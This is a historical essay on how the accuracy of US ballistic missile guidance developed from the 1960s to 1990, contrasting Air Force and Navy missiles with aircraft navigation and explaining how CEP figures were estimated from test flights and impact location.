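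Civilian leaders were less consistent. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued publicly that in a nuclear war the United States should try to destroy the enemy's forces and spare its cities. He soon put more weight on "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. Minuteman I was accurate enough for that. Yet the Air Force began developing Minuteman II in October 1963 and kept improving accuracy while assured destruction dominated official speeches. The more accurate missiles suited the war plans, which had never stopped giving priority to military targets.

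MIRVs made accuracy even more valuable because their smaller warheads had to land closer to a silo to destroy it. Minuteman II carried one warhead of about 1.2 megatons, while Minuteman III at first carried three of about 170 kilotons each. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, so the smaller warhead's radius was about half as large. Bunn and Tsipis give a lethal radius of 300 metres for a 550-kiloton warhead against a silo built to withstand 2,000 psi. Scaling from that figure gives about 390 metres for Minuteman II and 200 for Minuteman III.

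With its later CEP of 670 metres, a Minuteman II warhead would have had about a 21 per cent chance of destroying such a silo. A Minuteman III warhead needed a CEP of about 350 metres to have the same chance. Published estimates for the early Minuteman III fall above and below this, at 430 and 300 metres. So the large improvement in accuracy between the two missiles did little more than make up for the smaller warhead, but each missile now carried three warheads instead of one. Without better guidance, each of the three would have been much less useful against silos, though this would not have been a problem for an air force interested only in attacking cities.

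By the same calculation, one Minuteman I warhead would have had about a 5 per cent chance of destroying the silo. An MX warhead, with a quarter of the yield and a CEP of 100 metres, would have had about a 98 per cent chance. Ignoring breakdowns and the effects of one explosion on the next warhead, an attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance would have needed about ten Minuteman II warheads, but only one of the ten warheads carried by an MX.

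### The MX's floating sphere

For MX, the Air Force went back to an idea from Draper's laboratory, which Nuclear Weapon Archive credits to Philip Bowditch, an engineer there in the late 1950s. An ordinary guidance platform is mounted in pivoting frames called gimbals. If two of them line up, the platform can no longer turn freely in one direction, a problem known as gimbal lock. Bowditch proposed replacing the frames with a sphere that holds the instruments and floats in fluid inside a shell, free to turn in any direction.

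Inside the sphere, three gyroscopes and three accelerometers do the same work as in earlier systems. When the gyroscopes detect that the sphere has begun to rotate, three valves direct jets of fluid to turn it back. The fluid also carries heat from the electronics through metal shells to freon-cooled heat exchangers, which keep the temperature almost perfectly constant. Beryllium gave the device its stiffness, and MacKenzie named his chapter on it "The Beryllium Baby" after the metal.

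Kenneth Fertig led the sphere's development at the laboratory under a programme called SABRE. The Pentagon cancelled SABRE in 1969, when accurate missiles were becoming controversial in Congress, but the Air Force later revived the design for MX. Northrop won the contract to manufacture the sphere, and Autonetics, by then part of Rockwell, fitted it into the complete guidance system.

The first test flights were far more accurate than the Air Force had required, according to *Status of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Program*, a 1985 review by the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress. Northrop then had to build the units in quantity.

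GAO's *Delivery Problems With Inertial Measurement Units* (1987) lists contracts worth $1.66 billion for 174 units. More than half of that paid for development, but the production contracts alone come to about $6.1 million a unit. Shirriff puts the cost of an entire Minuteman III guidance system, including its computer, at $510,000, which is roughly $1.5 million in 1987 dollars. The MX's sphere and its electronics therefore cost around four times as much as the whole Minuteman III system.

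Northrop also delivered the first 62 operational units an average of 136 days late. By the end of September 1987 the Air Force had 28 MX missiles in silos, but only 18 were on alert, because it had no working guidance units for the rest. Thirty-five of the delivered units had failed at least once, with 54 failures in all. Of the 64 units built to the operational design, 28 were under repair.

The schedule caused some of this. In December 1982 Congress withheld the money for production because the Reagan administration could not persuade it that there was a sensible place to put the missiles. Development continued while the question of basing remained open (GAO 1984). When production began in 1984, the deadline for having ten missiles in service was still the end of 1986, so Northrop had 21 months to deliver the first units instead of 29.

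Other problems came from the design. The unit used flexible wiring that a subcontractor struggled to make, and its electronic parts had to survive the radiation from a nuclear explosion. Suppliers threw away many of the parts they made. The Air Force also blamed Northrop's management and withheld $108.9 million in payments. In one case, technicians had retested failed circuits on different equipment without asking an engineer whether that was reasonable.

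Northrop had planned to deliver 18 units in the last three months of 1987 but delivered four, according to the Los Angeles Times' January 1988 article *Problems Still Keeping 12 MX Missiles Out of Service*. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the Air Force expected contractors "to perform more miracles than God". At that point, 12 of the 30 MX missiles in silos were out of service.

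GAO also reported that units installed in missiles ran for an average of 3,441 hours between failures, or less than five months of continuous operation. That was slightly better than the Air Force had planned, but the figure excluded failures before installation, which were almost half the total. The Air Force had accepted high cost and a good deal of unreliability in return for accuracy. Airlines buying inertial systems in the same years wanted cheaper, more reliable units and would accept less accuracy to get them.

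### One nautical mile per hour

Aircraft navigation and missile guidance began in the same laboratories, with the same instruments. By the early 1960s the standard for an aircraft gyroscope was a drift of a hundredth of a degree an hour. This corresponds roughly to a position error of one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, for each hour of flight (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). Gyroscope drift alone accounts for about 0.6 of a nautical mile, and other errors in the system account for the rest.

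Twenty years later the standard had hardly changed. Airlines would accept an error of two nautical miles per hour of flight, and in the late 1970s the Air Force wanted its fighters' navigation systems to keep the error to 0.8 nautical miles per hour. Meanwhile, missile gyroscopes had improved so much that those in the MX drifted more than six hundred times more slowly than a typical aircraft gyroscope.

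Aviation met the easier of Draper's two 1947 goals, an error of one mile after an hour's flight, and mostly stopped there. Missile gyroscopes became about a hundred times more accurate than his harder, ten-hour goal required, although a missile needs them for only a few minutes.

Draper did not accept that aviation had finished improving accuracy, and he tried to sell the airlines more accurate systems. They did not want them. After seven hours over the Atlantic, an airliner with a standard system might be 13 kilometres from where its crew thinks it is, but by then it is within range of radio beacons on the coast, which the crew can use to correct the error. Airlines would have saved almost nothing by using a navigation system ten times as accurate. They would have saved money on every aircraft if the systems had broken down less often.

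Aviation engineers were ambitious, as the history of the laser gyroscope shows. A laser gyroscope measures rotation with two beams of light rather than a spinning wheel. The beams travel in opposite directions around a closed path. When the instrument rotates, the path becomes slightly longer for one beam and shorter for the other, so their frequencies differ in proportion to the rate of rotation. A team at Sperry first detected rotation with a laser gyroscope in January 1963, and several companies began work on the idea.

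The laser gyroscope proved very hard to turn into a product. When it rotated slowly, its two beams locked together and the signal vanished, so early instruments could not sense slow turns. Joseph Killpatrick at Honeywell solved this by shaking the whole device, with some randomness in the shaking to stop small errors from accumulating. In 1966 his team expected to reduce drift to a hundredth of a degree an hour within a year, but it took until 1974. The Air Force began flight tests of a Honeywell system in May 1975 and concluded that its position error grew by less than one nautical mile an hour.

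After twelve years of work, the new gyroscope was about as accurate as the mechanical ones it was meant to replace, but it still took over the market. Boeing wanted it for the 757 and 767 because it started quickly, produced a digital signal and was expected to be reliable. In 1978, 300 delegates from airlines and manufacturers met in Minneapolis to agree on a standard for the new systems. Accuracy was hardly an issue, since the laser system could meet any requirement they were likely to set. They argued instead about the size of the box, and Honeywell got the one it needed, which was 25 per cent larger than its mechanical rivals required.

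Honeywell advertised 8,000 hours between failures for its laser system on the new Boeings, more than twice the figure for the MX's guidance units. MacKenzie records that sceptics pointed to the larger box, which kept the laser system cool, and to Honeywell's extensive preventive maintenance. This dispute was about reliability rather than accuracy. By 1990 Honeywell had perhaps 90 per cent of the world market for inertial navigation in civil aircraft. Draper had regarded the laser gyroscope as a distraction from the pursuit of ultimate accuracy, but his customers had decided they did not need such accuracy in aircraft.

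Some military aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and for one of them, the B-52 bomber, the Air Force set a much tighter accuracy requirement than one nautical mile an hour. Honeywell won a share of this market with another kind of gyroscope, a spinning sphere held up by an electric field. But the Air Force relaxed the requirement for the B-1, the bomber meant to follow the B-52. A bomber has a crew and a radar, and can correct its position on the way.

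The cruise missile is a more striking case, because it was one of the weapons for which the Air Force had first wanted long-range inertial navigation in the 1940s. A modern cruise missile flies for hours at about the speed of an airliner, so a navigation error that grows by one nautical mile an hour would leave it kilometres from its target. Its designers chose to add terrain matching rather than ask for much better gyroscopes. A radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground, and a computer compares this profile with a stored map to locate the missile. A moderately accurate inertial system is then enough, because it only has to guide the missile to the next mapped area.

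In the 1980s the Air Force tried to bring the aircraft technology back to ballistic missiles. It wanted a small ICBM that could travel by road, and in 1984 it gave Honeywell $60.9 million and its rival Litton $74.8 million to develop laser guidance for it. The missile needed gyroscopes that drifted only between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of a degree an hour, partly because it would have to align itself before launch. That was 100 to 1,000 times better than an aircraft required and close to what physicists consider the limit for a laser gyroscope of that size. On the advice of Draper's old laboratory, the Air Force gave up on lasers and chose a modified version of the MX's guidance.

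This is difficult to reconcile with technological determinism. If inertial instruments had an inherent tendency to become more accurate, aircraft systems should have improved too, if more slowly. Yet their accuracy stayed almost the same, even though companies spent large sums on them and transformed how they worked. Aircraft did not need more accuracy because they could use beacons, radar or maps, while a warhead falling through space could not. That explanation depends on what customers wanted and what alternatives they had, so a determinist who relies on it gives up the claim that the technology set its own direction.

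The comparison is less useful for choosing between two other explanations, because both predict that missiles would become more accurate and airliners would not. The Air Force may have bought the accuracy its strategy required, as the airlines bought the reliability their business required. Or its laboratories and programme offices may have made more accuracy the expected next step.

### The plateau of the 1980s

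Even in missiles, accuracy improved more slowly after the MX. General John Hepfer, who had directed the MX programme, told MacKenzie that guidance had reached a plateau because engineers no longer had a few large errors to correct, but hundreds of sources of error, all about the same size.

In such a situation the cycle of reverse salients no longer works. If *N* independent errors each have size *e*, the total is

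total error = *e* × √*N*

A missile with 100 equal errors of 10 metres each has a total error of 100 metres. Eliminating one source, which might take a laboratory several years, reduces the total to 99.5 metres. To halve the total, engineers would have to eliminate 75 of the sources or halve all 100 errors. Because every source contributes equally, there is no obvious problem to solve next.

David Hoag, a senior engineer at Draper's laboratory who had led the technical work on Apollo's guidance, disagreed. He thought engineers could still have made missiles more accurate if someone had been willing to pay for it.

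Hepfer and Hoag may have been describing the same situation in different ways. When errors are few and unequal, an air force can improve accuracy a lot by paying for one better component, but when they are many and equal, it has to pay for a hundred better components at once. The formula doesn't rule that out, so in this sense Hoag was right. Both men had a stake in the question, since Hepfer had been responsible for the missile that marked the plateau and Hoag's laboratory earned its money from improvements.

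The record of the MX supports Hoag's emphasis. Northrop could barely manufacture the sphere the laboratory had already designed, and a more demanding version would presumably have cost more and failed more often. The Air Force chose to adapt the same instruments for its next missile. Better instruments also offered less improvement in accuracy, because guidance had become such a small part of the total error.

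An MX warhead already had a very good chance of destroying most silos, so each further metre of accuracy had less military value, while its price was rising. This explains the plateau without appealing to a law of technology. Accuracy could have levelled off earlier if the Air Force had valued it less, or later if the Soviet Union had hardened its silos much more.

### Whether engineers created the demand

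A laboratory that depends on guidance contracts has an interest in any strategy that requires better guidance. One might suspect that the engineers first convinced the Air Force it needed to destroy silos and then offered to supply the means.

MacKenzie interviewed many guidance engineers, as well as officers and former Secretaries of Defense, and found no evidence that the engineers created the demand for counterforce. The engineers might not have admitted to it, but the order of events also suggests that they didn't. The Air Force was already planning to attack Soviet forces in the bomber era, before any inertial missile could reliably hit even a city. And if the laboratory could create demand at will, it is hard to explain why SABRE, its most advanced project, lost its funding in 1969.

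The engineers still influenced what the Air Force asked for. An officer who wanted to destroy silos could write a requirement for it only if people he trusted told him it was possible. Draper's laboratory had been giving the Air Force such assurances since the 1940s, and members of the "guidance mafia" were both customers and engineers, which makes it hard to separate what the Air Force wanted from what the engineers offered. The engineers turned a general wish to attack military forces into a specific, affordable programme with a stated CEP.

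They persuaded the Air Force because it already wanted what they offered. Draper pitched the same instruments to the airlines just as confidently, but sold none.

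## The Navy first declines accuracy, then seeks it, 1955 to 1990

Draper's laboratory had more success winning contracts from the Navy. It has designed the inertial guidance for every ballistic missile the Navy has deployed, according to *Navy Strategic Systems*, a page by Draper, the company that the laboratory became. Yet for about twenty years the Navy behaved more like the airlines than like the Air Force. It wanted working missiles soon and showed little interest when contractors offered more accuracy. By 1990, however, it had deployed Trident II, which was about as accurate as the MX.

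### A missile for cities

Few admirals in the early 1950s wanted a ballistic missile. Many thought bombing cities was immoral and militarily useless, and they expected a missile programme to take money from aircraft carriers and cruise missiles. Liquid rocket fuel was also dangerous on a ship. In 1949 the Navy set fire to a V-2 on a mock-up of a ship's deck, and the damage put its engineers off ballistic missiles for years. Admiral Arleigh Burke overrode these objections after he became the Navy's senior officer in August 1955. He created a Special Projects Office outside the ordinary bureaus and put Rear Admiral William Raborn in charge.

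Raborn, a naval aviator, at first promoted a missile for attacking military targets. He wanted it to destroy Soviet air defences so that carrier aircraft could get through. In January 1957 he told the National Security Council that Polaris could destroy even very hard targets. The council gave Polaris a lower priority than any other long-range missile. That month, civilian analysts working for the Navy proposed that Polaris should deter war by threatening Soviet cities, above all Moscow. They thought a CEP of four miles would be good enough. Burke ordered the office to follow their study, although Raborn disliked the idea of burning cities.

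So the Navy gave up on accuracy after first trying to promote it. Targeting cities fitted Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation. *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (Spinardi 1990) argues that the Navy also wanted to avoid competing with the Air Force for the same mission, so it wanted Polaris to be accurate enough for cities but not for counterforce. Navy spokesmen talked of "finite deterrence", a small force that could survive any attack, and contrasted it with Air Force "overkill".

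Eisenhower had been unwilling to pay for a third medium-range missile alongside the Army's and the Air Force's, so a Navy copy of either would have been easy to cancel. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* treats Polaris as an example of the general rule that a service should present a new national programme as an innovation rather than an expansion of an existing role.

After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik in 1957, the office moved the first submarine patrol forward from 1963 to 1960. According to Spinardi, it set goals for accuracy and yield but did not require a missile to meet them before going to sea. The first Polaris fell short of its intended range and yield, and it had electrical faults that crews could not repair on board. The office had put the schedule first, and it turned to reliability with the next version.

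The city mission influenced the warheads too. The area that a blast wrecks grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds, so several small warheads wreck more ground than one large warhead of the same total yield. Polaris A-3, which entered service in 1964, dropped three 200-kiloton warheads around a single target. In megatons, the equivalent is

3 × 0.2^(2/3) ≈ 1.03

The three warheads therefore covered as large an area as a single one-megaton warhead, with a combined yield of only 600 kilotons. They were better suited to attacking Moscow than a silo, against which they were a poor weapon.

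A-3 was also far more accurate than the first Polaris, partly by accident. Earlier versions stopped the rocket by venting its exhaust forwards, and the hot gas disturbed the warhead. A-3 ejected its warheads sideways and needed no vents. A determinist can fairly cite this case, because accuracy improved even though the Navy had not made it a priority. But the designers treated the gain as a chance to make the guidance system smaller and lighter.

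### Two responses to the Air Force

In the 1960s the Special Projects Office still declined to compete with the Air Force on accuracy. Its technical director, Levering Smith, was known as an opponent of counterforce, and the office had no financial reason to change course. McNamara wanted Polaris as a reserve that would survive a nuclear war and keep Soviet cities under threat. Between 1960 and 1964 his department extended the programme's budget seven times, while denying the Air Force money for a new bomber.

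The office kept some counterforce ideas as a backup, including a star tracker and a single large warhead for Polaris A-3, but it had dropped them by about 1964. By then almost all of the programme's 1957 leaders had left. Most of the former leaders who later gave interviews believed that the programme had always been about retaliation against cities. The organisation had largely forgotten Raborn's original pitch.

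Some naval officers wanted to compete directly with the Air Force. They formed the Great Circle group, which held that the Navy should be able to do everything the Air Force could do. In 1967 the group became a formal office for strategic weapons. Rivalry with the Air Force could therefore lead to opposite policies. The Special Projects Office protected its missile by making it different from the Air Force's, while the Great Circle group wanted to protect the Navy by building missiles that could do the Air Force's job equally well.

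### Aiming from a moving submarine

Matching the Air Force would have been hard, because a submarine's crew does not know its exact position. The submarine's inertial navigation system drifts, as an aircraft's does, and the error can become large over days. The crew can correct it with signals from radio beacons or satellites, but to receive them the submarine has to put an antenna near the surface, where an enemy might detect it.

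Any error in the submarine's estimated speed also carries through the missile's whole flight. The guidance system must be given the direction the missile is facing as well, and there can be no surveyed monuments beside a submarine to measure it from.

Stellar-inertial guidance is inertial guidance corrected in flight by sighting a star. Above the atmosphere, a small telescope on the guidance platform points at one chosen star, and the computer compares the star's observed position with its predicted position.

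Suppose the submarine is one nautical mile from where its crew believes it is. At launch the platform is level for the true position, but the computer uses the supposed position to calculate where the star should appear. One nautical mile on the earth's surface corresponds to a sixtieth of a degree, so the star appears that far from where the computer expected it. The star is also out of place if the platform has turned slightly around the vertical and faces the wrong way.

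A single sighting gives only two numbers, the star's displacement in each direction across the sensor. Two numbers cannot determine all three unknowns: the errors in the submarine's north-south position, its east-west position, and the platform's heading. It seems the missile would need a second star.

It can manage with one because it does not need to know all three errors, only where the warhead would land. If the earth were a perfect sphere that did not rotate, these errors would leave the shape of the trajectory unchanged and simply rotate it around the earth's centre. Any such rotation has a part that turns around the line from the earth's centre to the target. That part leaves the point of impact where it was, so the computer can ignore it. The rest of the rotation is exactly what the missile can measure from a star directly above the target:

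miss = R × α

Here R is the earth's radius and α is the angle in radians by which the star is out of place. An error of a hundredth of a degree means a miss of about 1.1 kilometres. The computer cannot distinguish an error in the crew's position from one in the platform's heading, but both would cause the same miss and need the same correction. In practice, a bright star is rarely exactly above the target, and gyroscopes drift during flight, so engineers choose the most useful star available.

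### Poseidon gains a star tracker and loses it

In November 1964 the Pentagon approved a more accurate successor to Polaris that would carry MIRVs, and this missile became Poseidon. Paul Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, and Rear Admiral George Miller hoped it would let the Navy take over some of the Air Force's counterforce work. The Special Projects Office instead wanted multiple warheads so that it could attack a city with more of them than defences such as Moscow's could shoot down.

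The office therefore chose a small re-entry vehicle, the Mark 3, over larger Air Force designs. Poseidon could carry up to 14 of these, each yielding about 40 kilotons. A full load covered as much area, by the two-thirds rule, as one warhead of about 2.1 megatons. But each warhead had only about a 6 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 psi, an estimate scaled from the lethal radius given by Bunn and Tsipis.

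Kearfott, a company that made navigation instruments, proposed stellar-inertial guidance for Poseidon. The office thought it would add cost and complexity for a mission that did not need it. Some engineers also objected in principle to making guidance depend on a star, because inertial guidance had been adopted for needing nothing from outside the missile. MacKenzie found that the proposal set the Navy's guidance specialists against its navigation specialists. Both groups had a stake in the decision, because a star tracker that corrected the submarine's navigation errors during the missile's flight would have reduced the need for better navigation equipment on board the submarine.

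According to Spinardi, the office accepted the star tracker only because the Department of Defense pressed it to. Then the Nixon administration promoted the new guidance in public, and members of Congress began to ask whether such accuracy would threaten the Soviet deterrent. The government cancelled the tracker in December 1969. Navy leaders, who had never asked for it, did not much mind. Poseidon went to sea in 1971 with purely inertial guidance.

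The Air Force lost its SABRE project in the same year but later revived it. Both services faced similar political opposition and could draw on much the same technology, but only the Air Force wanted accuracy and therefore fought for it.

### Trident I and the argument from range

The Navy's next missile began with Strat-X, a study that compared ways of preserving the ability to destroy Soviet cities even if the Soviet Union built missile defences. Lloyd Wilson, a Pentagon official, started the study in late 1966 in response to Air Force pressure for a very large new ICBM. The chapter *Strat-X, ULMS and Trident I* (2009), from Spinardi's history of the Navy's missiles, suggests that he may have intended the study to stop the Air Force missile. The Navy proposed a submarine missile with a range of about 11,000 kilometres, which would have given submarines some fifteen times as much ocean to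 hide in as they had with Poseidon.

Disagreements over the new submarine's reactor delayed the full design, so the Navy first built a smaller missile, Trident I, that would fit Poseidon's launch tubes. Its range was about 7,400 kilometres, compared with Poseidon's 4,600. The office wanted it to be as accurate as Poseidon despite the extra distance.

The same error in heading causes a larger miss at longer range. By the formula used earlier for Minuteman, the sideways miss is proportional to sin(*d*/R), which rises from 0.66 at Poseidon's range to 0.92 at Trident I's. A heading error of a sixtieth of a degree therefore causes a miss of about 1.7 kilometres instead of 1.2. Errors in velocity also cause a larger miss, because the missile flies for longer.

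A star tracker was the cheapest way to compensate. The office could keep Poseidon's basic guidance system and add the tracker, which private companies had kept developing after 1969. Submarines would also need fewer position fixes, so they could spend less time near the surface. The office adopted stellar-inertial guidance to help submarines hide, though it had earlier rejected the technology as a way to hit silos.

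Some officials may have supported longer range for something other than the official reason. Spinardi reports that some outside the programme office saw it as a cover for counterforce, because Congress was less likely to object to longer range. The office does not seem to have shared this plan. When Trident I entered service in October 1979, its CEP was about a quarter of a nautical mile, or 460 metres, roughly the same as Poseidon's eight years earlier. Engineers could probably have made it more accurate if they had tried to get the most from the new technology.

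How much a star tracker adds depends on how well the submarine already knows its position. Suppose the star can fix the point of impact to within 300 metres and the submarine's own navigation can do so to within *n* metres. The best combination of the two has an error of

300*n* / √(300² + *n*²)

If the crew has just taken a good position fix and *n* is 150 metres, a star sighting only reduces the error to 134 metres. If the submarine has been hiding for days and *n* is 1,500 metres, the sighting reduces it to 294 metres. These figures are invented, but they show that the tracker matters most to a submarine that has been avoiding the surface.

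### Schlesinger's options

The pressure for real accuracy came from civilian leaders. James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, thought American war plans gave a president no useful options. The smallest planned attack on Soviet military forces used about 2,500 weapons and by one estimate would have killed 16 million people, so Soviet leaders were unlikely to recognise it as restrained.

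Schlesinger wanted limited nuclear options, small attacks on selected targets that would give the enemy a reason to stop because it would still have cities to lose. President Nixon approved the policy in January 1974. The policy made Poseidon look almost useless for anything but an all-out war. Each warhead had a 6 per cent chance of destroying a silo, so an attacker would have needed about 40 warheads, the full load of nearly three missiles, for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo.

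When Schlesinger pressed the Navy about accuracy, he found that it could not fully explain why its missiles missed, because it lacked the statistical models to trace a miss to its causes. He met Levering Smith, and in 1974 the Navy began the Improved Accuracy Program, first to understand the errors and then to find ways to reduce them. Spinardi notes that the Pentagon did not set a required CEP. Studying accuracy committed the Navy to less than promising a silo-killing missile would have, and it let Smith's engineers decide what was possible.

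The Navy considered three ways to improve accuracy: GPS signals, a warhead that steered itself to the target, and better stellar-inertial guidance. It chose stellar-inertial guidance, which it already understood.

Congress gave the Navy another reason to cooperate. In the mid-1970s, Congress declined to pay for a second Trident missile but supported the Air Force's MX. The Navy had been advertising Trident's range and survivability without mentioning accuracy. By 1977 the Navy was promising a larger payload and "improved accuracy" in its booklet on the programme, and Congress allowed work on Trident II to proceed.

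### Accuracy as a requirement

In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which told planners to prepare flexible attacks on Soviet forces, command posts and political leaders. Many of these targets were underground. The directive strengthened the case for an accurate submarine missile, which the Navy had already been working toward for six years through its Improved Accuracy Program.

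Fear that the land-based missiles were vulnerable to attack mattered at least as much, because they were the only US missiles for striking hardened targets. The MX still had no acceptable base, so politicians who opposed it could support Trident II as an alternative. Trident II became the first Navy missile with a clear requirement to destroy hardened targets.

Engineers replaced Trident I's star camera, a vibration-sensitive television tube, with a charge-coupled device, the kind of sensor later used in digital cameras. They also improved the submarines' navigation equipment, adding an electrically suspended gyroscope, the type Honeywell had sold for the B-52.

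The Navy also had to map gravity. The star method requires a level platform, but an undersea mountain or trench pulls a plumb line slightly off the vertical. The computer can then wrongly treat the tilt as an error in the submarine's position. A tilt of one arcsecond, a 3,600th of a degree, corresponds to 31 metres on the earth's surface. This hardly mattered for Poseidon but took up a large part of Trident II's error allowance. The Navy used the Geosat satellite to measure the height of the sea surface, which varies with gravity, and developed instruments to measure gravity variations on board.

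The table shows the effect. The chances are calculated with the kill probability formula, using a lethal radius scaled from Bunn and Tsipis. They do not account for breakdowns.

| Missile | Approximate range (km) | Yield of each warhead (kilotons) | CEP (metres) | Chance of one warhead destroying a 2,000 psi silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris A-1 (1960) | 2,100 | 600 | 3,700 | 0.5% |
| Poseidon (1971) | 4,600 | 40 | about 430 | 6% |
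| Trident I (1979) | 7,400 | 100 | about 460 | 9% |
| Trident II (1990) | over 7,400 | 475 | 90 | over 99% |

Trident II's larger warhead improved its chance of destroying the silo, but its greater accuracy mattered more. Trident II's warhead with Trident I's CEP would have had a 24 per cent chance, while Trident I's warhead with Trident II's CEP would have had a 92 per cent chance.

Even so, the Navy did not build the best silo-killer it could. One design for Trident II left out the third stage to make room for at least two more warheads per missile, or 48 more per submarine. The Navy kept the third stage and the extra range it provided. It also did little to let a commander change a submerged submarine's targets quickly, which a long and flexible nuclear war would have required. The office accepted the accuracy that civilians demanded but still cared more about keeping submarines hidden.

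Critics in the 1980s called the Trident II wasteful and destabilising. An article published by the Naval Submarine League put its cost at $7 billion so far, with $45–50 billion planned over the next decade, and dismissed both charges as myths. Both sides were partly right about stability. A president whose missiles are hidden at sea does not have to launch them early to avoid losing them, but Soviet commanders with missiles in silos had as much reason to fear a Trident II as an MX.

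### How much rivalry explains

Rivalry with the Air Force explains well why the Navy first declined to pursue accuracy, since the Navy had much the same technology available and chose a missile that would not compete with the Air Force's. The rivalry explains less well why the Navy changed its mind, because the Great Circle group had been arguing since the 1960s that the Navy should compete, and had repeatedly lost. Spinardi, who studied the programme with MacKenzie, concludes that bureaucratic politics explains the long resistance, but that wider changes in American defence policy caused the shift to counterforce.

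In *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, Cote (1996) agrees that intense competition with the Air Force produced Polaris, but he attributes Trident II to cooperation between the services, with the Navy building a complement to land-based missiles rather than a substitute. He finds the link between service relations and the missile weaker for Trident II, and he is mainly interested in how doctrine changes rather than in guidance. Still, his account fits the order of events better than one in which the Navy simply raced the Air Force to an accuracy of a hundred metres. He also argues that civilian leaders can use rivalry between services for their own ends. McNamara's generosity to Polaris and Schlesinger's pressure on Smith both suggest that civilians had more influence than an account based only on service interests would allow.

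Strategy alone does not easily explain when the Navy sought accuracy. American war plans gave priority to Soviet military forces throughout the period, yet the Navy built missiles designed to strike cities until the 1980s. Official strategy seems to have affected naval missile guidance only when an individual official pressed the programme office and Congress was willing to pay.

The Navy's record is also hard to reconcile with technological determinism. Between 1971 and 1979 its missiles gained a star tracker and much more range but became no more accurate, while the Air Force kept improving Minuteman III. Spinardi (1994), in *From Polaris to Trident*, asks whether weapons technology is a tool of society or a force of its own, and concludes that it is neither wholly out of control nor very much under control. For example, the office adopted the star tracker for range and concealment, but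 this preserved the technology that Schlesinger's successors later used against silos.

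## How accuracy figures were produced and disputed, 1962 to 1985

When Schlesinger asked the Navy why its missiles missed, its engineers could not fully explain. The Air Force understood its own missiles better, but it too had to estimate their wartime accuracy, because nobody had fired a Minuteman from Montana at a silo in Siberia. A CEP came from laboratory measurements, a few dozen test flights over the ocean and a good deal of calculation.

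### From the test bench to a CEP

Engineers first measure the errors of each gyroscope and accelerometer on the ground and combine them into a rough figure for the whole guidance system. But these tests leave out much of what happens in flight. An instrument at rest undergoes only the acceleration due to gravity, while in a rocket it may undergo ten times as much. An error that grows with the square of the acceleration will be a hundred times larger at ten times the acceleration. Bunn and Tsipis add that the instruments affect one another in complicated ways when the rocket shakes them, and that nobody can realistically test re-entry on the ground.

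The main estimate therefore comes from test flights. In the early 1980s the United States typically flew a new type of ICBM 25 to 30 times early in its deployment, then five to ten times a year to detect any deterioration in storage. Tests were few because one missile often cost more than $10 million. For the yearly tests, the Air Force picked missiles at random. The crew first brought the missile to alert in its silo. If it did not respond, the Air Force recorded a failure and tested it no further. Otherwise the missile went to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where technicians replaced the nuclear warheads with instruments. A randomly chosen crew then launched it towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands.

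In flight the missile broadcasts telemetry, which is measurements of its thrust, fuel flow, vibration and guidance, while radars and telescopes track it. Analysts spend months studying the results. They can compare the velocity the guidance system calculated with the velocity the trackers measured, and how the gap changes over time points to its cause. If an accelerometer reads slightly high by a fixed amount, the gap grows steadily. If it misreads acceleration by a fixed percentage, the gap grows fastest when the missile is accelerating hardest.

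The analysts put these errors into an error model, which in its simplest form is a sum:

miss = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ

Each *e* is the size of one error, and each *s* is how far one unit of that error moves the point of impact. The instruments' errors should be much the same on any route. The values of *s* change with the route, but engineers can calculate them for a route nobody has flown. Soviet missiles, for example, usually flew about 6,500 kilometres in tests but would have flown nearly 10,000 in many wartime attacks. The formula used earlier for Minuteman gives a sideways miss about 17 per cent larger at the longer range for the same small error in heading. Arthur and Kemp have published similar calculations for various trajectories that include the effects of gravity and the atmosphere.

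Without telemetry, the number of flights would be uncomfortably small. If the impacts scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, the typical uncertainty in a CEP estimated from *n* independent flights is about

CEP / (2√*n*)

After 25 test flights, a missile with a true CEP of 200 metres could easily appear to have a CEP of 180 or 220 metres. The estimate would be wrong by more than 40 metres about one time in twenty. Putting several warheads on each missile improves the estimate less than flying the same number of warheads on separate missiles, because warheads on one missile all depend on the same guidance system.

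### Finding the splash

The analysts also need to know where the warhead came down, which is hard to determine when it falls into the Pacific. David Stumpf's history of impact location, which the Air Force Historical Foundation republished, covers more than a dozen systems.

One of the earliest ways to find where a test warhead had landed used sound in the deep ocean. Sound travels more slowly in colder water and faster under higher pressure. In the Atlantic, these two effects make it slowest at a depth of about 1,300 metres. Sound travelling above or below this depth bends back towards it, so it can cross an ocean without being weakened by the surface or the sea floor. In one experiment, hydrophones (underwater microphones) detected the explosion of a 6-pound TNT charge 5,700 kilometres away. A test warhead could carry a small bomb that exploded as it sank. The times at which the sound reached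 three shore stations were enough to work out where it came from.

The sound ended abruptly, so operators could time it to within a twentieth of a second, during which it travels about 75 metres. Uncertainty about its speed was a bigger problem. If the assumed speed is wrong by one part in 5,000, the calculated distance from a station 1,000 nautical miles away is wrong by 370 metres. Experiments from 1961 to 1964 showed that the speed sometimes held steady for a month or two, but that nobody could predict it from the time of year. Range engineers therefore measured the speed shortly before and after each missile flight by setting off charges at surveyed positions near the expected impact.

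Where a range had a fixed target area, engineers could locate an impact by listening for the splash. They laid five hydrophones on the sea floor in a pentagon between 9 and 44 kilometres across, with a sixth in the middle. In 1961 tests, the error in locating an impact inside a large pentagon was about 9 metres. But Stumpf gives an accuracy of only about 90 metres for locating actual Polaris warheads that landed off Antigua and Grand Turk.

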